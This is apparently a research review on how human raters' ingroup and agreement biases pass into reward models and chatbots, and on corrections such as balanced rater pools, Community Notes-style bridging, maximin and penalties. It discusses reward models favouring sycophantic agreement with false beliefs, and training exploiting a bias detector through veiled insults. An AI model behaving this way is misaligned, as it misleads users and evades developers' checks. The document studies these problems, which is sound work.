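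A developer who checks only the overall win rate can get the direction of the bias wrong, because the bias B averages log-odds. Suppose that raters prefer the joke about B 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, where that joke is vile. The joke about B wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the first nine pairs have log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth has log-odds of −4.6, so their average, B, is about −0.09 and the average reward favours jokes about A.

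The formula won't fit perfectly when the raters belong to groups that rank answers in different orders. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive B still guarantees a reward gap in the same direction if it is large enough:

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 20% and 80% and B is 0.22, the theorem guarantees the gap as long as the average error is below about 3.5 percentage points. With larger errors, the gap may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed.

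### Tests on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from public datasets and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

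The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on 30–40% of the prompts, and gave corrections the higher score on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across datasets and reward models, and slightly larger when the user challenged the chatbot's answer.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher than correction, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. The researchers had measured these reward gaps on answers from a different model, so the prediction didn't depend on reusing the same answers.

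Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, however small its lead. If a chatbot's jokes about A and B are equally common and score the same except for a tiny bonus for mocking B, it will tell a joke about B 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% with N = 4. Real jokes also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect. If the scores of both kinds of joke follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and jokes about B score 0.22 higher on average, best-of-two picks a joke about B 53% of the time.

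These experiments strongly support the link between reward gaps and behaviour. They are weaker evidence about where the gaps come from, because Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the human labels behind the reward models. The researchers instead connect raters to reward through theorems that assume unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it.

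### When the person who asks also labels

Raters might reward agreement because it seems supportive or polite, even when they don't share the user's view, or because they prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second motive should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person always shares the prompt's view. They conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than hiring independent raters, but they have not tested it.

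In the worked example, if users label answers to their own prompts and the prompts reveal their group, the reward gap is the full 0.49 in favour of insulting the other group. At β = 5, a user from either group would then get the answer that insults the other group 92% of the time. If independent raters label the answers instead, and 73% of them are from A, every user would get the answer that insults B 75% of the time.

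Independent raters therefore produce a smaller bias than users' own labels in this example, but it always runs in the same direction. The bias from users' labels changes direction with the user, as in the earlier example of thumbs-up ratings from both parties. Shapira and colleagues' statistic can likewise be positive for prompts on both sides of a dispute.

People who press feedback buttons are labelling answers to their own prompts, so the conjecture applies to them. Even if the conjecture is right, hiring independent raters won't remove agreement that comes from politeness. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. A developer could compare the two motives by having both the prompt writers and strangers with known views label the same answers.

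### Training models on one group's labels

Training separate models on different groups' judgements is the most direct way to find out whether differences between raters carry over to a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants used 5-point scales to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

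The researchers trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot to favour preferred answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model then scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
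| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest, at about 3 to 5 percentage points, and each appeared only in the quality that the ratings measured. Keeping every rating, instead of only the majority's verdict on each answer, mattered more than the raters' gender and reduced toxicity by a further 0.084.

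Ali and colleagues show that differences between groups can pass into a trained model, but they did not test ingroup bias. Everyone rated the same kind of material, and no conservative was asked to compare an attack on conservatives with an attack on liberals. Participants also rated answers one at a time, so how strict they were in general may have affected the results in a way that it would not in direct comparisons.

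Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences*, came closer to testing mixed pairs. They showed each of 1,000 US raters 20 pairs of comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The pairs came from a set of 1,500 that the researchers selected because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Raters could say that deleting only one comment would be unfair, that deleting a particular one would be more justifiable, or that deleting either one alone would be acceptable.

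Political independents were more likely than Democrats to want equal treatment, while Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats. People with less education were also more likely to want equal treatment. For this analysis, Lerner and colleagues combined all the answers that allowed unequal treatment, so the results don't show which group raters wanted to protect. The original answers are public, so other researchers could check whether raters were more willing to delete comments about their own group.

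Lerner and colleagues next trained classifiers on each demographic group's labels and tested how well they predicted other labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of the model trained on the opposite group, with Democrats and Republicans paired.

| Labels to predict | Model trained on the same group | Model trained on the opposite group |
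|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Republicans | 58.9% | 58.8% |

The middle column is clearly higher only for white raters and for people under 38. It would be higher for every group if each model had learned its own group's outlook. Models trained on ratings from different genders, races and age groups did differ significantly in accuracy on a common test, but a group's own model did not consistently work best for that group.

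This is weak evidence against the transfer of bias from labels to models. The models were not much better than chance, so they had learned little about anyone's outlook. Most of the older data also contained no personal opinions, so the models learned from raters' guesses about what the average American would think. A Democrat and a Republican who disagree about a comment may still make the same guess about the average American.

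### Stereotypes in hate speech classifiers

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Davani, Atari and colleagues studied raters' beliefs about the groups targeted by hate speech. In their first study, 857 US adults rated eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then judged whether each of 56 social media posts about those groups was hate speech.

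People applied the hate speech label more often to posts about groups they considered competent. Each extra point on the 8-point competence scale was associated with about 3% more hate labels, so someone who gave a group the top score would apply about 23% more than someone who gave it the bottom score. How warm people considered a group made no significant difference. The study didn't test whether people rated their own group as more competent, but if they do, this would be another source of ingroup bias.

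The later studies used a corpus of 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. Davani and colleagues had no record of the assistants' own beliefs, so they estimated stereotypes from how closely group names were associated with words for warmth and competence in English text. The pattern was reversed in this corpus, where posts about groups whose names were associated with competence received fewer hate labels. The researchers suggest that trained raters concentrate on groups that are frequent targets of hate.

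When Davani and colleagues trained a classifier on this corpus, it made more mistakes about groups linked in language to coldness and incompetence, flagging more harmless posts about them and missing more hateful ones. A one-point increase in a group's competence score went with 20% fewer false alarms and 10% fewer misses.

There is only indirect evidence that the classifier learned its stereotypes from people, as the paper's title suggests. Only the first study measured raters' own stereotypes, and the classifier didn't learn from those raters. The classifier was also built on BERT, a language model that had already learned word associations from a large body of text and could have supplied the stereotypes even if the raters had none.

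### Audits of reward models

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between demographic groups in the average scores of all eight leading reward models it tested. The differences were smaller in the two models that ranked highest on a standard benchmark. Gaps in average scores are hard to interpret because they can cancel in training, as the 0.24 bonus for white people and men did in Demir and colleagues' audit.

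Audits that compare answers to the same prompt are more informative. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models that can score answers. In one test, each model chose between two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it.

A version of Skywork chose 64% of the gender stereotypes and 58% of the stereotypes about occupations, but 43% of the racial ones and 40% of the religious ones. These opposite leanings almost cancelled in the average, so its overall rate was about 51%, which looks neutral. A developer who checks for ingroup bias with one overall figure could miss it for the same reason, for example if a reward model favours one side on abortion and the other on gun control.

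Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse. A second test, which compared sentences that differed only in their pronouns, gave less consistent results. Skywork preferred the male version 73% of the time, while Eurus preferred the female version 65% of the time. Clearer instructions reduced Skywork's preference to 61%, so part of that preference depended on how the instructions were worded.

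These models had learned from partly overlapping preference data. If that data contained a strong shared bias towards one gender, the models should have leaned the same way. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore attribute much of the gender preference to quirks of individual training runs. A bias in a reward model is not enough to show that its raters had the same bias.

Opinions seem to vary less between reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) treats a model's scores for possible answers to survey questions as its opinions, and compares them with the answers of different demographic groups. The ranking of groups from best to worst represented was much the same for every reward model. One would expect this if the models shared a source of bias, such as similar raters or similar underlying language models.

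The clearest evidence that group preferences in a reward change what a model produces comes from images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that reward models for picture quality gave scores that depended on the race and gender of the person shown, in patterns that resembled real-world demographics. Optimising images for these scores shifted the mix of people shown. A request for a picture of a doctor creates many mixed pairs, because each candidate shows a different person and any of them could be a good picture.

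For text, Demir and colleagues followed the effect through training. They started with a small model that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that mentioned no people. It treated the groups almost identically, but it wasn't very helpful. Training against the Skywork reward model made it more helpful and less even-handed. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, its answers came to depend more on race and gender. Its longer answers contained more stereotypes and more unrequested remarks about the person's background.

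Training had widened a small preference in the reward into visible differences in behaviour, much as the exponential formula predicts. Part of the change might have accompanied any gain in helpfulness, since a model that says little of use has few ways to treat people differently. The audit also concerned the person described in the prompt, whereas Enock and colleagues studied the target of an attack. Demir and colleagues didn't trace Skywork's preferences to the people or AI models that had supplied its training labels.

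## Corrections: rater pools, bridging, separate reward models and AI raters

Developers can try to remove group bias while they collect labels, or later, when they turn the labels into a reward. They can also replace some human raters with AI models.

### Balancing the rater pool

A developer can balance a pool by asking raters which groups they belong to and hiring equal numbers from each group. Or the developer can hire whoever is available and give the smaller group's labels more weight. In the earlier example, 73% of the raters belonged to group A. The two groups have equal influence if each label from group A counts as 0.68 of a label (50/73) and each label from group B counts as 1.85 (50/27).

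Weighting makes the results noisier because the smaller group's labels now count for half of the total. If group A supplies a share p of the labels, n weighted labels are about as precise as 4p(1 − p)n labels from a balanced pool. So 10,000 weighted labels from a 73–27 pool are about as precise as 7,900 balanced ones, but if one group supplies only 5%, that falls to about 1,900. If that 5% comes from two people, weighting also magnifies whatever is unusual about those two.

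As with user reports, balancing the rater pool cancels the bias only if both sides are equally biased. It also covers only the groups the developer thought to ask about. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may contain no Muslims, and balancing many traits at once soon becomes impractical. Weidinger and colleagues needed raters from combinations of just two traits, race and gender, and still could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

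### Matching raters to targets

Matching sends each attack to raters from the attacked group, as Weidinger and colleagues did. This prevents outsiders from missing or excusing the attack, but it builds in any ingroup bias, so it is even-handed only if every group is equally protective of itself. In Enock and colleagues' experiment, Republicans flagged abuse of their own party 54.9% of the time and Democrats 46.1%. At those rates, matched raters would flag abuse of Republicans 8.8 percentage points more often than abuse of Democrats, compared with 6.3 points for a balanced pool.

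Matching also suits flags better than preference labels, which compare two responses. If one joke mocks Democrats and the other mocks Republicans, a rater from either party belongs to the group mocked in only one of them.

The red-teaming project also used arbitration, in which a third rater judges cases where two others strongly disagree. According to Weidinger and colleagues, arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and often identified the word in dispute, such as "promotes" in a disagreement over whether a fictional story promotes hate. The researchers based this on reading examples and didn't measure whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate. The arbitrators also came from the attacked group, so they could correct one rater's mistake but were likely to share any bias common to the group.

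People may also argue less productively when they know each other's politics. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, had 432 people write notes correcting misleading political posts. Pairs then discussed their notes in a chat and agreed on a joint version. On a scale from 0 to 10, experts rated the joint notes 0.76 points higher than the individual ones when partners did not know each other's party, but only 0.16 points higher when they did. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt, but both groups had one, so that would not explain the difference between them.

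These participants wrote together, whereas an arbitrator only reads what others wrote. The result still supports showing arbitrators the other raters' arguments without identifying each rater's party. Leaving out the party takes no extra effort, although the arguments will sometimes reveal it.

### Written rules and mixed batches

A written rule can settle in advance some of the questions that divided Weidinger and colleagues' raters, such as whether to blame the chatbot when a user tricks it into producing harmful content. This leaves raters less room to favour their own group.

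Rules can't settle how nasty an insult is, and raters may apply a rule unevenly without realising it. Stray and colleagues' results on fairness suggest that asking raters to be fair might change little.

Showing raters attacks on several groups together may work better. In Enock and colleagues' work, the asymmetry in reporting was about a third as large with a mixed feed as with a single-target feed, and a reduction of this size cut the reward gap in the worked example by about two-thirds. The method requires no information about the raters. But the evidence comes from two separate samples of people flagging comments, so a developer should test the method by randomly assigning raters mixed or single-target batches.

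### How bridging works

Bridging combines ratings so that content scores well only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, where members rate one another's notes. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

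Here μ is the overall mean and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note term, i_n, is the approval left after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. In the original version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40. The current version also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

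The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, by minimizing the squared prediction errors. Although it uses no labels for who is on the left or the right, the scale that emerges in practice corresponds closely to that divide.

The fitting also penalises large terms. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). The penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no support.

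A small invented example shows what this does to one-sided support. Suppose the general mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for everyone. A "helpful" rating is then 0.7 above expectation and a "not helpful" rating is 0.3 below. Let e_u be this difference, and give left-wing raters a factor of −1 and right-wing raters +1. With the raters' terms fixed, the algorithm chooses i_n and f_n to minimise:

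sum of (e_u − i_n − f_u × f_n)² + 8.97 i_n² + 1.79 f_n²

| Ratings | Note term, i_n | Note's viewpoint, f_n | Does the note pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 left and 20 right, all "helpful" | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 right, all "helpful" | 0.11 | 0.56 | No |
| 20 right "helpful", 20 left "not helpful" | 0.16 | 0.48 | No |
| 40 right and 10 left, all "helpful" | 0.55 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 4 left and 4 right, all "helpful" | 0.33 | 0 | No |

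The first two notes have 40 "helpful" ratings each, but the second scores only a fifth as high because all its support comes from one side. Ten "helpful" ratings from the left raise its score from 0.11 to 0.55.

Bridging can also correct for an unbalanced pool. Suppose the same 40 right-wing and 10 left-wing raters judge two jokes, and everyone approves of the joke about the other side and disapproves of the joke about their own. The joke about the left gets 80% approval and the joke about the right gets 20%, but their note terms are close, at 0.17 and 0.14.

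In this example, with enough ratings, i_n is the midpoint between the two sides' average reactions. Bridging therefore works like an automatically balanced rater pool and has the same weakness. If the right-wing raters keep their bias but the left-wing raters give both jokes 0.5, the midpoints are 0.45 for the joke about the left and −0.05 for the joke about the right.

### Why most notes never appear

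X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm, publishes about 6%.

The penalty on i_n is one cause. In the last row of the table, eight people from both sides all approve of a note, and it still fails. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions. A third of them would pass if they went on receiving ratings of the same quality, but 44% of the older notes in this third received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

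A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score under the algorithm. If the rater approves of nearly everything, the rating may be only slightly above expectation, which pulls down the average of a note close to the threshold.

Notes also fail because one side rejects them. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI models wrote notes, but none of the notes passed. The algorithm uses only ratings, so it can't distinguish an accurate correction from propaganda if one side rejects both equally firmly.

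In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, because nobody has a complete record of which real notes deserve to appear. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes whose helpfulness was known. The algorithm suppressed more than 40% of the helpful notes in every version of the simulation, and more than 80% when some raters were far more generous than others.

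In these simulations, ingroup preference means choosing to rate notes from one's own side. The model already assumed that people rate such notes more highly. Adding ingroup preference suppressed more of the helpful notes and raised the share of published notes that were unhelpful.

Developers who pay raters can avoid some of these problems. They can assign items, so raters can't seek out content from their own side. In a smaller simulation where every rater judged every note, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes, although that simulation was easier in other ways too. If a developer adapted bridging to preference labels, differences in raters' generosity would also matter less, because they cancel when a rater compares two answers.

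Feedback buttons offer less protection because anyone can press them. Truong and colleagues found that Community Notes broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, even without coordinating. Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but above that share, the hostile raters were influencing the verdicts used to filter them.

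### Training AI writers on bridging scores

A developer can also use a bridging score as a reward. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI models that write notes. A reward model would first predict how various types of users would rate a draft. The system would then calculate the note term those ratings would produce and train the note-writing model to raise it.

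This reward model keeps people's opinions separate until the last step, while an ordinary one merges them into a single score during fitting. A chatbot trained this way would also gain less by siding with the user, because the other side's predicted rating would count too.

X already trains a version of the model Grok on what people have previously found helpful, and uses it to write proposed Community Notes (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). In June 2026 this AI writer wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

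The writer succeeds partly because one component predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note and another deletes notes that start badly. This selection saves raters' time but may also steer the writer away from posts on which the two sides disagree. Miller and colleagues measure success by the community's ratings, so their results don't show whether the notes were more accurate.

A test of a different AI writer suggests that the two sides may not benefit equally. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, published 1,614 AI-written notes on X. On the scale from 0 to 1, these notes scored about 0.10 higher than human-written notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The raters could see that an AI had written the notes, so some may have reacted to the label. Li and Bakker had not trained their writer on ratings, so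 the result doesn't show whether training on a bridging score would close this gap.

Li and colleagues warn that such training could teach the model to write notes that persuade both sides but are false, or to settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new approach. Blandness would be a bigger problem for a chatbot, because users may ask it for a political joke rather than a carefully sourced correction.

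### Separate reward models for separate groups

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit one reward model per group, each with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. If the groups are unknown, the developer can estimate them with a mixture model. This means guessing which raters belong together, fitting a reward model to each cluster, reassigning each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, and repeating the last two steps.

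The developer then has to combine the scores. Averaging them gives each group equal weight, however many raters it has. Lerner and colleagues found that an equally weighted ensemble of classifiers, one per demographic group, worked better across combinations of groups than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels.

A maximin objective instead protects the group that is worst off. If r_g is group g's reward model, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise:

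the smallest value, over all groups g, of the average of r_g(y)

The average is over the chatbot's answers y. Developers would normally also keep the penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

In Stray and colleagues' approval ratings from 2026, the balanced answers scored at least 0.68 with both sides, while every other kind of answer scored 0.64 or less with one side. Maximin therefore selects the balanced answer whatever the mix of raters, whereas a simple average would favour the liberal answer if liberals had a large enough majority.

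This calculation works because everyone used the same approval scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 10 to every score in one group's model would make that group look well served, and maximin would then ignore it. The developer has to choose a common reference point, such as each group's average score for the same set of answers, and assume that a one-point gap means as much to one group as to another.

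Maximin can also reward a group for being more biased. Suppose members of A lose 1 point when a joke mocks A, members of B lose 0.2 when a joke mocks B, and neither group minds jokes about the other. If the chatbot mocks B in a share q of its jokes and A in the rest, A's average loss is 1 − q and B's is 0.2q. Maximin minimizes the larger loss, which happens when the two are equal, at q = 5/6, so the chatbot mocks B in about 83% of its jokes. This may be reasonable if jokes about A really do more harm. But if members of A are just quicker to take offence on behalf of their own side, B gets mocked more because of A's bias.

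The evidence that separate models capture real differences is mixed. Ali and colleagues found modest effects from training on different groups' ratings, but in Lerner and colleagues' tests, a group's own classifier often predicted its labels no better than the opposite group's classifier did. When that happens, separate models add cost and noise without representing anyone better.

### A penalty on the unwanted feature

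The methods so far change how the developer combines judgements. Another option is to leave the judgements alone and subtract something from the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. They show that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is:

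λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

As before, β is the strength of training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) with and without the feature. For group bias, A could be 1 when an answer insults B. In the worked example with two insulting answers, β was 5, m₁ was about 3.02 and m₀ was 1, so λ is ln(3.02)/5, or 0.22. This exactly cancels the reward gap and returns the split between insults from 75–25 to 50–50.

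The correction only restores the starting point. If the chatbot insulted B in 70% of its answers before training, it will still do so afterwards. A separate penalty for every prompt would be hard to apply in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

Building a reliable detector for A is the hardest part. Shapira and colleagues point out that answers can take a side through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose half of the insults to B are open and half veiled, and the detector catches only the open ones. With the penalty of 0.22 on open insults, training would reduce them from 25% of answers to 17% and raise veiled ones from 25% to 50%. The chatbot would still insult B twice as often as A, mostly with veiled insults that the developer's detector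 misses.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Their version applies only when the user's belief is false. That condition is workable for factual questions, but many political disputes have no agreed answer, so a developer would have to decide which kinds of agreement to penalise.

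### AI raters with written principles

A developer can replace human raters with an AI model that reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that would be equally acceptable if the parties were swapped". The model's choices become preference labels. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by models, since such feedback might not inherit annotators' biases.

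AI raters don't tire, and they are much easier to test for bias than people. A person who reads the same insult twice with the party names swapped will probably notice. A developer can show an AI model the two versions in separate sessions, then discard any verdict that changes with the name. This detects bias about which party is targeted, but not bias about the stance a comment takes.

The developer needs such tests because AI judges have their own biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a preference for gender stereotypes in most purpose-built reward models. Clearer instructions weakened one model's preference for male pronouns, so a written principle may reduce these biases without eliminating them.

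Having one model play many people may not recreate a diverse rater pool. When Giorgi and colleagues tried this, Solar, the main model they tested, did not reproduce human raters' biases. Three other models gave similar results, with correlations between their biases and people's ranging from about −0.14 to 0.11. When the descriptions of the person were shorter, Solar's answers were even closer to those it gave without a persona.

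When a persona did change the labels, the change could be large. Solar was less likely to label attacks on bisexual people as hateful when it played Christian raters than when it played other raters. The difference was about 23 percentage points, which is the intensity of the bias (−0.84) multiplied by its prevalence (0.27). The drop was similar for attacks on men when Solar played straight raters. A developer who used these labels would be training on the model's simulation of how Christians and straight people judge hate speech.

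Giorgi and colleagues included political ideology among the raters' traits, but the attacks in their dataset weren't classified by the target's politics, so their results don't show whether a model playing a Republican would protect Republicans as real Republicans do. All four models were also small and are now old. A developer could run Enock and colleagues' name swap on a current model with partisan personas and compare its flagging rates with the published human rates.

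AI can also assist human raters without replacing them. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI model attack a note and another defend it, with a person judging the debate. The debate could help raters notice a misleading source, but a persuasive model could also mislead them.

### Whose knowledge and which groups

Corrections that reduce differences between groups can also remove knowledge that only one group has. Suppose that 5 raters in 100 recognise the antisemitic insinuation in the chatbot's story about a banker who looks after "his own kind", and the other 95 find the story acceptable. If both kinds of rater are spread evenly across left and right, the bridging formula from the earlier example gives the story a score of 0.60, well above the threshold. A balanced pool would also approve it.

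Filtering out unreliable raters could make this worse. In the system described in *Community Notes by X*, a person's ratings count in the final calculation only if roughly two-thirds of them match the eventual verdicts. According to the post, this rewards people for predicting the group's opinion as well as for giving their own. If a developer used such a filter for hate speech, raters who regularly noticed what others missed might be the first removed.

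Matching keeps this knowledge, and a separate reward model for each group can too, but both also keep the bias. They work only for groups the developer chooses to recognise. Recognition gives a group power, which under maximin comes close to a veto. A developer who recognised supporters of an extremist movement as a group would have to protect their preferences too.

Designers still have to make choices about divisions when an algorithm finds them. The Community Notes algorithm finds the main division itself, but its designers decided to allow only one. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division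 in this second way, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

The single-scale model treats the latter notes as less helpful and doesn't record that people at one end of the second scale supported them. Some may in fact be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether the system should publish these notes, because that depends on which disagreements it ought to bridge. An AI developer faces the same question when raters' opinions of an answer about vaccines depend on how much they trust health agencies but not on their party.

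Having outsiders arbitrate might preserve more of what affected groups know. Members of the attacked group would first explain their flags, and raters from other groups would then read the explanations and judge again. If the outsiders now see the insinuation about the banker, the flag no longer depends on group membership. If they understand the explanation but still disagree, the cause could be the first group's bias, the outsiders' prejudice or a real difference in values. The developer would then have to decide whose judgement counts.
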